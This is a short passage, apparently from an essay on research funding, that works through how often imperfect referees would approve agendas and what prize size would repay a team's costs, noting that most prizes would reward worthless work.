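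The 70/20 referees from the $200,000 example would approve a quarter of all agendas. A prize of £400,000 for each approved agenda would therefore repay, on average, a team that had spent £100,000 on an idea it could not assess itself. But 18 of every 25 prizes would go to worthless work. Judges who waited ten years would probably do better, though few small teams could afford to work that long without a grant.
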